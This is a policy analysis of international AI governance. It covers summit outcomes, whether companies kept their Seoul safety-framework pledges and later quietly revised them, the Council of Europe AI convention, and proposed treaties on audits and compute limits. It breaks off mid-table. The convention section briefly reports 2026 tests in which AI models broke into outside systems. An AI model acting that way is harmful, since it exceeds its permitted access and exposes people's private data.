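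Critics thought the organisers had dropped the hardest questions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). AI companies made two new promises in New Delhi, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Neither promise deals with severe risks, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all.

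S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said the organisers had deliberately tried to democratise the summit, which drew 300,000 people after the closed meeting at Bletchley. Access to AI is also a more pressing problem for most of the countries that signed than testing models that their companies do not build. These are good reasons for the summit's agenda, but they do not explain why governments promised so little on access as well.

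### The Hiroshima reporting scheme

In 2023 the G7 adopted the Hiroshima Process principles and voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 had the OECD run a common reporting framework to show whether developers were following the code, which opened at the time of the Paris AI summit. Developers describe their own practices in the framework, and the OECD publishes their answers.

This scheme is closer to pledge and review than the summits are, because each participant has to account for its own conduct. Researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology evaluated the first reports and recommended improvements, some of which the OECD included in a second version in May 2026. But the scheme has no official reviewers who can inspect a company, and a company can stop reporting at any time. Political support may also be weakening. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026)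 note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders did not mention the scheme in the texts they adopted in June.

### The UN Global Dialogue

In the non-binding 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly then set up. All 193 member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part.

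The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a non-binding summary instead of negotiating a declaration. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise and risks, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

The preparations show why a stronger text would have been difficult. Of the groups that sent more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most others put safety first. A 40-member scientific panel also presented a report, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

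Some participants in a later Brookings discussion called the dialogue abstract, while others saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape global AI governance. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls the dialogue a welcome beginning. Its future is uncertain because the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

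### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The company commitments from Seoul are a better test of unenforced pledges than the government declarations, because they are individual and much more specific. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes several promises that outsiders can check:

- Each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.
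- The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.
- If a company changed its approach, it would explain the change publicly and give its reasons.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. Six published nothing, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not complied nine months after the deadline.

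The deadline seems to have influenced some companies. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI. Companies could also have been preparing for EU rules that took effect six months later, but the cluster of publications around the summit is hard to explain without the pledge. Some of the frameworks were incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the pledge.

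*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks' content. It scores them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the greatest risk it is willing to accept.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion that it ignores, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. Anthropic scored 26% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 41% on reducing them, and 49% on governance. These four groups of criteria have equal weight, so its overall score is 34%.

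That was the highest score; the median was 18%, and the lowest was Cohere's 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores cannot be explained only by nuclear power's standards being too demanding for a young industry.

Companies never promised to meet all 65 criteria, so the scores do not directly measure compliance with the Seoul text. They do show how little a company can write and still claim to have kept its promise. For example, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. G42's third-place ranking needs some caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped the company write its framework.

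Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks more broadly at what companies do. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators. The table compares the Seoul signatories' grades with their framework scores.

| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Safety Index grade, 2026 |
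|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

Z.ai broke the promise to publish a framework and still got a better grade than xAI, which had published one. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That objection to the grade may be reasonable, but Mistral should still publish the framework it promised.

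No one outside the companies can say how closely they follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that external assessments are limited and there are no standardised audits. In one publicly known failure, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether companies keep their promise to explain changes to their frameworks. It traces 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters, for instance, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, and then checks whether the company's own explanation identifies the change and its direction.

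Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation. In these, 64% of the material changes failed the check. For about half of those, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed, and for the rest it mentioned neither. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", and gave doubling the rate as an example. It removed the example and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them, which appears to break the Seoul promise outright.

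Three-quarters of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But companies also added 173 commitments, and if these count as changes, the share falls to just under half. AI models did much of the coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, so independent human coders still need to check the study. Zhu's other checks of the coding changed the figures by a few points but did not reverse the findings.

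The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous would require the greatest sacrifice from a company, and it has held up worst. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But this finding depends much less on the reviewers' judgement than the institute's grades do, since anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

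Most signatories published a document, which takes little effort, but the leading companies retreated from the promise that could make them lose their lead. Free-riding would produce this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

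Companies kept some of their earlier promises better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the Biden administration, and the top six each reached at least 66%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The guidance may have helped, or companies that care more about safety may have been more likely to join. These scores are not directly comparable with the median of 18% because the studies used different criteria.

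Voluntary commitments can also lead to laws. Wildeford compares them to the safety practices that early airlines adopted, which later became regulations. Common practice can help a court decide whether a company was negligent. In California, safety frameworks quickly went from voluntary to legally required, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice must now give their frameworks to the AI Office.

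The new rules have not yet made revisions clearer. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, but they can do so in general terms without listing what they changed. In Zhu's sample, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards, although with only eight revisions the difference means little. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

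### Proposals for an AI Paris Agreement

Several writers have suggested that governments adapt the Paris Agreement to AI. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers a broad agreement worthwhile partly because it would show that rivals can still cooperate. It also acknowledges that countries could free-ride by making weak pledges, and notes that most experts who compare AI and climate governance prefer a scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel. Perlo views the climate talks less favourably, since they took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. Perlo therefore wants governments to start discussing binding rules for advanced AI now, so that a draft is ready if severe risks appear.

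The proposal by Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, goes furthest. In a 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, which is available as Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio combines the voluntary, regularly updated commitments of the Paris Agreement with "testing, limits and verification" from nuclear arms control. The agreement would include:

- common definitions of frontier models and thresholds for closer scrutiny
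- mandatory incident reporting and shared standards for evaluation
- protection of model weights
- independent testing of systems that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making

Technical bodies would keep these elements up to date, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

This would correct the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, that nobody could check or enforce them. But it would give up much of what made the Paris Agreement easy to join. If incident reporting were mandatory, countries could not write their own commitments on it. The United States has also rejected even the mildest forms of global AI governance. Palacio does not explain how governments that distrust one another would agree on the inspectors or the penalties.

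### A worked national pledge

A government can credibly pledge only what it controls. Canada could promise that its AI Safety Institute will evaluate a certain number of models each year, since it has already promised the institute money. It could not credibly promise that every developer will submit its models before release, because no Canadian law requires this. Pledges would therefore differ between countries with frontier developers and those that mainly buy AI from abroad. This table shows an invented example of each.

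| Part of the pledge | Country with frontier developers | Country without them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | From January 2028, independent evaluators will test every frontier model before release. | From January 2028, public bodies will buy only frontier models that have passed such a test. |
| Incidents | The regulator will pass reports of serious incidents to other countries within 30 days. | The regulator will report harm from imported models in the same format. |
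| Ethics | Ministries will publish a register of all AI systems that decide welfare claims. | The same |
| Resources | A testing institute with 150 staff | Ten specialists in a laboratory shared with neighbouring countries |
| Yearly report | Models released, tested and withheld | Models bought, and how many had passed a test |

Pledges on AI safety are hard to add up because they have no common unit. Analysts can add up climate pledges because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from. The equivalent for AI safety would be the amount by which a pledge lowers the risk of disaster, which nobody can measure. Computing power is easy to count, but it measures the size of a training run and is a poor guide to how safe the resulting model is. Spending and staff numbers measure the effort put into safety rather than the reduction in risk.

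The most practical measure is probably the share of frontier models that independent evaluators test before release. Suppose developers in country A release ten such models in a year and evaluators test nine, while developers in country B release five and evaluators test one. Coverage is 90% in A and 20% in B. The counts can be added across countries to give a combined coverage of 10 out of 15, or 67%.

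The measure is also easy to manipulate. If B raised its definition of a frontier model until only its tested model qualified, its coverage would rise to 100% and the combined figure to 10 out of 11, or 91%, without any extra tests. A quick test would also count as much as a thorough one. Countries would need to agree on a definition and a minimum test before they wrote their pledges, which brings back some of the negotiation that the bottom-up route is supposed to avoid. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul would have been a first step toward such an agreement.

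### Could a national strategy serve as the pledge?

Most of the 95 existing national AI strategies would make poor international pledges as they stand. Their timetables don't match, many of their safety provisions have no deadline or responsible agency, and a reviewer would have to find a few relevant sentences among plans for jobs and data centres. Submitting them would still save governments work, and a government may take a plan more seriously if its own ministries wrote it for their own purposes.

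A short annex in a common format would solve much of this. Each government would state who will do what, by when and with what money, and link each promise to the part of its strategy that supports it. Singapore, for example, could list its promise to assess the need for a general AI law, but would have to add a date. A newly elected government could still replace the strategy, but it would have to submit a new annex and explain any promise it dropped.

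An annex cannot make governments ambitious, because they could fill it with measures they already have, as many do with climate pledges. For example, the United States could list its voluntary review of June 2026, which gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Other countries would learn something useful from the listing, but it would not change what any developer does.

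### Objections

AI may also change too fast for a system of periodic pledges. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued through a five-year round like those of the Paris Agreement, the tasks would be at least 380 times as long by the end. Even if pledges were renewed yearly, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between renewals. A technical body could update definitions and tests more often than governments renew their pledges, much as Palacio suggests, but governments would have to accept changes to their duties that they had not individually approved.

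Another objection is that few countries have frontier developers. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Even a hundred pledges from countries without frontier developers would do little to make frontier models safer. Wide participation would help more with ethics provisions such as public registers, which a country can adopt on its own.

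Countries without AI developers can still make testing a condition of buying a model, and a large group of buyers might persuade companies to accept that condition. This does not work for models that a company uses only internally. For those models, the pledges that matter are American and Chinese. Each government would want to know that the other was keeping its word before slowing down its own companies.

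## The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty can make such promises legally binding, but the Council of Europe's convention does little to restrain frontier developers. It requires every party to pursue aims on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves most of the means to national law. It is also not yet in force, so even the EU, the only signatory to have ratified it, does not have to carry it out.

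### What the negotiators removed

The Council of Europe's member governments began exploring a treaty in 2019. According to Vladislava Stoyanova's article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert committee considered two models in 2020. An ordinary convention would have imposed concrete obligations and given rights to people and companies. The committee saw three reasons for a framework convention: it was too early for detailed rules, more states would accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

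Negotiators from the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, finished drafting the convention in March 2024. The first public draft, from June 2022, was much more specific than the final text.

| Subject | Draft of June 2022 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The same rules for public and private actors | States must address risks from companies, by means they choose |
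| People affected by AI | Rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know they are dealing with AI | Duties on states to provide remedies and to "seek to ensure" that people know |
| Risk levels | Three, two of which could lead to bans | None |

The risk levels were dropped within months, and the rules for companies and most of the individual rights were dropped in July 2023. Critics said that the involvement of countries such as the United States had weakened the safeguards. That may be true, but outsiders cannot show who asked for which change because the governments' positions are confidential. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had called for a binding instrument "addressed to all stakeholders", but it still "warmly" welcomed the finished draft, which addresses only states.

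### One clause, three different duties

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to the AI systems of public authorities at every level, from ministries to town councils, and of private actors working on their behalf. If a town hires a company to run software that decides welfare claims, the state has the same duties as if the town ran the software itself.

For companies acting on their own account, the state only has to "address risks and impacts". When it signs or ratifies the convention, it must declare whether it will apply Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive obligations, or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a state may fulfil this duty through administrative or even voluntary measures, without passing a law. The report helps readers understand the text but is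 not an authoritative interpretation.

Three signatories to the Council of Europe convention had made declarations by October 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database. The table shows how these declarations apply to a private bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan.

| Signatory | What it declared | What it would owe the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors | Measures that cover the bank on each subject in those chapters, such as privacy, complaints and risk management |
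| Ukraine | It will take "other appropriate measures" | Some measure that addresses the risks, which could be guidance or an industry code |
| EU | It will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act, with help from other EU law | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, along with rules such as data protection |

These declarations determine what each signatory would owe the others, but they do not stop Ukraine from passing a stricter law than Norway's. A party can change its declaration at any time, so Norway could later switch to "other appropriate measures".

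Norway's commitment is broader than Ukraine's, but it may be less demanding than it looks. Most articles in Chapters II to VI require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the explanatory report, existing laws, guidance and internal procedures count as measures. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart for similar reasons. The clearest difference is that Norway must have measures in place on every subject, while Ukraine can decide which risks need a response and what kind.

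The EU's declaration refers to a specific law, which makes it the easiest to check. But if the convention took effect before December 2027, the EU would be relying on duties for high-risk AI that had not started, and its other laws would have to fill the gap.

Each party writes its own declaration, much as countries write their own pledges under the Paris Agreement. Those pledges must be renewed regularly, but the convention does not oblige Ukraine to revise its declaration. The drafters only "expect" countries that choose the looser option to develop their approach over time.

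### Security, defence and research

The convention treats the same technology differently depending on who uses it and for what. Suppose four organisations in one country use the same face recognition program:

- The police search for a burglar. The convention applies, because ordinary law enforcement is within its scope.
- An intelligence service looks for a foreign spy. The state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. It must still respect its other obligations under international law, including human rights treaties.
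- The army selects targets. The convention does not apply to national defence at all. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute.
- A start-up develops a new version in its laboratory. The convention does not apply until the system is available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights. Secretly testing it on passengers in a railway station would probably bring it within the convention.

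If a program has both civilian and security uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. But it sets up no body that could overrule a government's claim that a particular use protects national security. Other parties to the convention could object and ask for talks.

The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, since developers can test or use a model internally for months before releasing it. The exemption would probably not cover tests like those in 2026 in which models broke into outside systems, because a break-in can expose people's private data. The convention is therefore easier to apply to such incidents than the EU's AI Act, whose research exemption is disputed. However, a state would only have to address the risk, and could use voluntary measures if it had chosen that option for companies.

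The exemption also does not affect Article 25, under which parties must exchange useful information "as appropriate", including about risks that arise in research. A government that learned of a dangerous laboratory result would therefore have some duty to tell the other parties if it affected human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It could still keep the result secret on grounds of national security.

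### Principles and remedies

Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles in wording of varying strength. Parties must have measures to "ensure" transparency and oversight, accountability, and the protection of privacy. They must also have measures to "respect" human dignity and autonomy, and measures "with a view to ensuring" equality. They only have to take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability. The principle on safe innovation only calls on them to enable supervised test environments "as appropriate".

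Reliability is the principle closest to a safety provision, since the explanatory report says it includes robustness, safety, security and accuracy, but it has some of the weakest wording in the chapter. The weak wording fits the convention's purpose, but it means a state could comply fully and still have few rules on the risks that worried governments at the Bletchley summit.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. If software leads a town to reject someone's welfare claim, Article 14 requires the state to have measures so that:

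1. the relevant information about the system is on record and, where appropriate, available to the claimant
2. the information is sufficient for the claimant to contest the decision
3. the claimant can complain to a competent authority

These duties apply only if the system can "significantly affect human rights". The second duty applies only if the system also made or "substantially informed" the decision. Each state defines these terms for itself, so a government might argue that a system that only sorts claims for officials does not meet them. A state must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them and its legal system allows them.

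Under Article 15, people affected by such a system must have the procedural safeguards that existing law gives them. The explanatory report suggests that these should include human oversight, such as a review before or after the decision. States must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice, but police would not have to give one if it would defeat the purpose of an investigation.

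### Risk management and bans

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing, and they must apply repeatedly over a system's life. A state can write risk categories into law or leave the assessments to those who build and use the systems. It can also require assessments only for certain kinds of system.

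According to Stoyanova, the lack of fixed risk levels does not necessarily make the convention weaker than the EU's AI Act. Software for asylum cases can fall outside the Act's high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and companies and regulators may disagree about what that means. The convention has no such categories, so a system cannot fall outside one. Stoyanova's point about coverage is fair, but once the Act classifies a system as high-risk, the provider has a list of duties and can be fined for breaching them. Under the convention, the provider's duties depend entirely on national law.

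The clause on bans leaves even more to each government. Every party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that examined the question and found no such use would have complied. Two parties could therefore disagree completely about using AI to score citizens' behaviour, for example, without either clearly breaching the clause.

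### Oversight, reports and the conference

Each party must have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is probably the convention's most demanding institutional duty, but a state can give the job to an existing agency, such as a data protection authority, or to a unit inside a government department if the unit can work independently.

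International supervision is weaker. The parties meet in a conference, which can identify problems, make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention, and help settle disputes. The conference has no fixed schedule, but must meet if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks.

The Council of Europe says on its website that the conference will determine how far parties are implementing the convention. How well it can do this depends on rules that do not exist yet. Each party must report on its activities within two years of joining, but the treaty does not specify how often it must report after that, what a report must contain or who will examine it. The treaty also does not provide for expert reviews like those under the Paris Agreement. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force,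 so a single party could block a demanding review.

People who believe a state has breached the AI convention cannot bring a case under it to an international court. They may be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council's members under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court often cites other treaties when it interprets that convention, so Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to influence human rights law. This could eventually give the principles more force in Norway or the United Kingdom, but the court has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States.

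### Ratification so far

Nine states and the EU signed the convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. *Eunews* quoted the Council's secretary general at the time, Marija Pejčinović Burić, as hoping that ratifications would follow "quickly". The EU was the first to ratify, 20 months later, on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory that June (Council of Europe, 2026).

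The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 it had one, and there were no reports of another by early December. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

| Signatories | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Member states of the Council of Europe | 15 | 0 |
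| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| EU | 1 | 1 |

The EU's ratification counts once but covers 27 countries, because agreements that the EU concludes also bind its members. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed the convention separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) notes that the AI Act "fully harmonises" EU rules, which probably explains why the EU acts alone. The three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members will therefore most likely have to come from the 15 that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

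The convention would enter into force three to four months after the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification on 15 January 2027, for example, would bring it into force on 1 May.

### Does the convention add anything?

The convention's explanatory report says that no provision "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". Article 4 requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations. Stoyanova points out that the experts' 2020 study had identified a lack of specific obligations as a gap for the treaty to fill, and doubts that the final text fills it. Article 10 gives states that already forbid discrimination little guidance on how to check an algorithm for it.

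The convention's defenders can reply that it creates a shared minimum. Before it, a government could treat principles such as transparency and accountability in AI as optional guidance. A party to the convention must adopt measures on these principles and is accountable to the other parties, but it may protect people more strongly. It also cannot choose which articles to accept, because the convention allows only one reservation.

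The convention lets a federal state enter a reservation limiting its obligations in areas that belong to its states or provinces, as long as it applies the convention to its central government. Where it cannot make the states or provinces legislate, it only has to inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. This could matter a great deal in North America. If the United States ratified on these terms, the federal government could leave much of the work to states such as California, which would not have to act.

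The convention sets a real but low minimum standard, and parties can leave it fairly easily. A party can withdraw by sending a notice, which takes effect after three to four months. A new government could therefore end its country's duties under the convention faster than many parliaments could repeal a statute, though any national laws passed to carry out the convention would remain.

The other benefit is a permanent forum, a conference that could compare national measures, develop common methods of risk assessment and propose additional agreements with more precise duties. Neither the Council nor its members have to do any of this, and the conference can start only once the convention is in force. For now, the critics have the stronger argument about the text, and the forum has no record yet to judge.

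### What a state with a weak strategy would have to change

The table shows the least a country could probably do to comply with the convention if its only AI policy were a strategy that says "We will use AI ethically". The country in this example has ratified the convention and already has privacy and discrimination laws, a data protection authority, and courts that hear complaints against officials.

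| Duty | Could existing arrangements be enough? | Likely minimum change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight (Article 26) | Partly | Give the data protection authority responsibility for the convention, and more staff |
| Records on systems that significantly affect rights (Article 14) | Probably not | Instruct public bodies to keep them and share them with those affected |
| Complaints (Article 14) | Probably | Make sure the courts or an agency can deal with decisions based on AI |
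| Risk management (Article 16) | Probably not | Require public bodies to assess, document and monitor risks |
| Bans (Article 16) | No | Examine whether any uses need one |
| Companies (Article 3) | Possibly | Declare "other appropriate measures" and issue guidance |
| Reporting (Article 24) | No | Submit a report within two years |

These changes would considerably improve on the strategy. Someone would be responsible for oversight, public bodies would have specific tasks, and the government would have a deadline for reporting. However, the country would not need an AI statute or fines, and the convention requires only "necessary" resources, without specifying a budget. Depending on its commitment, a government could use ratification to get a much stronger law through parliament or just send a few circulars to its ministries.

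States that took no part in negotiating the convention, such as Kenya and Singapore, cannot join until it is in force. Even then, they need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers and the consent of every party.

Canada has signed the convention and could probably ratify it without passing the kind of AI law that its parliament failed to adopt. Its directive on automated decisions already requires federal departments to assess their systems. For companies, Canada could declare that it will take "other appropriate measures" and point to its privacy law and its voluntary code on generative AI. It could also use the federal reservation for matters that belong to the provinces. Independent oversight would probably take the most work, since the Treasury Board, which issued the directive, is a committee of government ministers.

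## Proposed treaties on advanced AI

The Council of Europe's convention leaves most decisions about frontier developers to national law, but several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would leave much less to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would require developers of powerful models to pass audits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) would have an international body certify national regulators, and would cut trade with countries that fail certification. Governments are not negotiating any of these treaties.

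| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Superintelligence agreement | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Audit models above a computing threshold and pause any that pose an unacceptable risk | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations, along with research that leads towards superintelligence | Regulate developers to an international standard |
| Who checks | National AI safety institutes and accredited private auditors | An international technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | An international body checks the regulator, and the regulator checks companies |
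| Penalty for a state | None specified | Sanctions, then action to disrupt its AI development | Loss of certification and of trade in AI products |
| National law required | Power to enter companies, test models and stop training | Bans on training and research, and compulsory registration of chips | Licences for developers, and import and export controls |

### Audits that can stop a model

Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. They and Martin reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and built their Conditional AI Safety Treaty from the common elements. Under the treaty, a company could keep developing a powerful model on condition that it passed these checks:

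1. A computing threshold picks out the models that need oversight. The paper does not give a number, because it wants AI safety institutes to set and revise it.
2. The institutes, or other public bodies, test the model at intervals during its development. They get more access than ordinary users, which can include the model's weights and the ability to retrain it.
3. Accredited private auditors examine the company's security and its management of risks.
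4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure that development pauses.

According to the proposal, the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, but it could not work without the United States and China.

Its trigger for a halt is ambiguous. According to one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next sentence requires a pause only if the institutes "determine" that it does, which shifts the burden to them. Inconclusive tests would therefore stop the model under the first rule but not the second.

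Test results would often be inconclusive. The UK's own institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Negotiators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof when results are inconclusive, and that decision could matter more than where they set the threshold.

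An institute may be able to run sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because it lacks the access and security clearance to test others. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. The US institute's role has already changed with a new president, so a foreign government could reasonably doubt its independence. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave enforcement to each state and do not say what would happen to a state that let its own company carry on.

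Most countries would need a new statute to comply. The EU would probably have to change least, since the European Commission can already demand access to a model and restrict its sale. Canada would need a law to back up its institute.

### A ban on the largest training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their draft agreement would therefore stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. It sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

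- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over its code and data for review. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Existing models could stay in use, but developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The ban would cover training runs well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its developer could not legally train it again from scratch.

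The agreement would enforce these limits through hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes a secret run of that size impractical. But they would reach 10²² in only about 15 days, so a small group could fairly easily carry out a run that required approval without getting it.

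Limits on computing would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to get more capable AI from less computing, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the draft's most controversial part. In the United States, for example, researchers would likely challenge such a law as a restriction on free speech. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress.

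Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country worked on superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft compares such action to past interventions against illegal weapons programmes, so it could include force.

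### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an international AI organisation that would set standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them, but would never inspect companies itself. Countries would license developers that train models above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations, and cloud providers could refuse to serve anyone without a licence. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft.

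A country that failed the check would lose its certificate. Certified countries would then have to stop importing products that rely on its AI, and could stop selling it the specialised hardware it needs. Any that went on trading would lose their own certificates, so each would have a reason to enforce the penalty. Parties to the ozone treaty have used trade measures in a similar way.

Governments would give up less control under this design than under the other two, but the penalty, which could hurt a country that exports AI services, would do little to one that uses its most powerful models only at home. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which imported goods relied on uncertified AI. And as the paper's title indicates, the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a risky project to its defence ministry.

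### Why a fixed computing threshold ages

All three designs use computing power to decide which models need attention. Regulators can measure it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable. But there is no agreement on how much computing power makes a model dangerous. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

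Any fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, each year better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a limit that starts at T would have to fall to T/3ⁿ after n years to keep blocking models of the same capability. The table applies this formula to the draft's limits on training and on unmonitored chips.

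| Years after the start | Training limit needed, in operations | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
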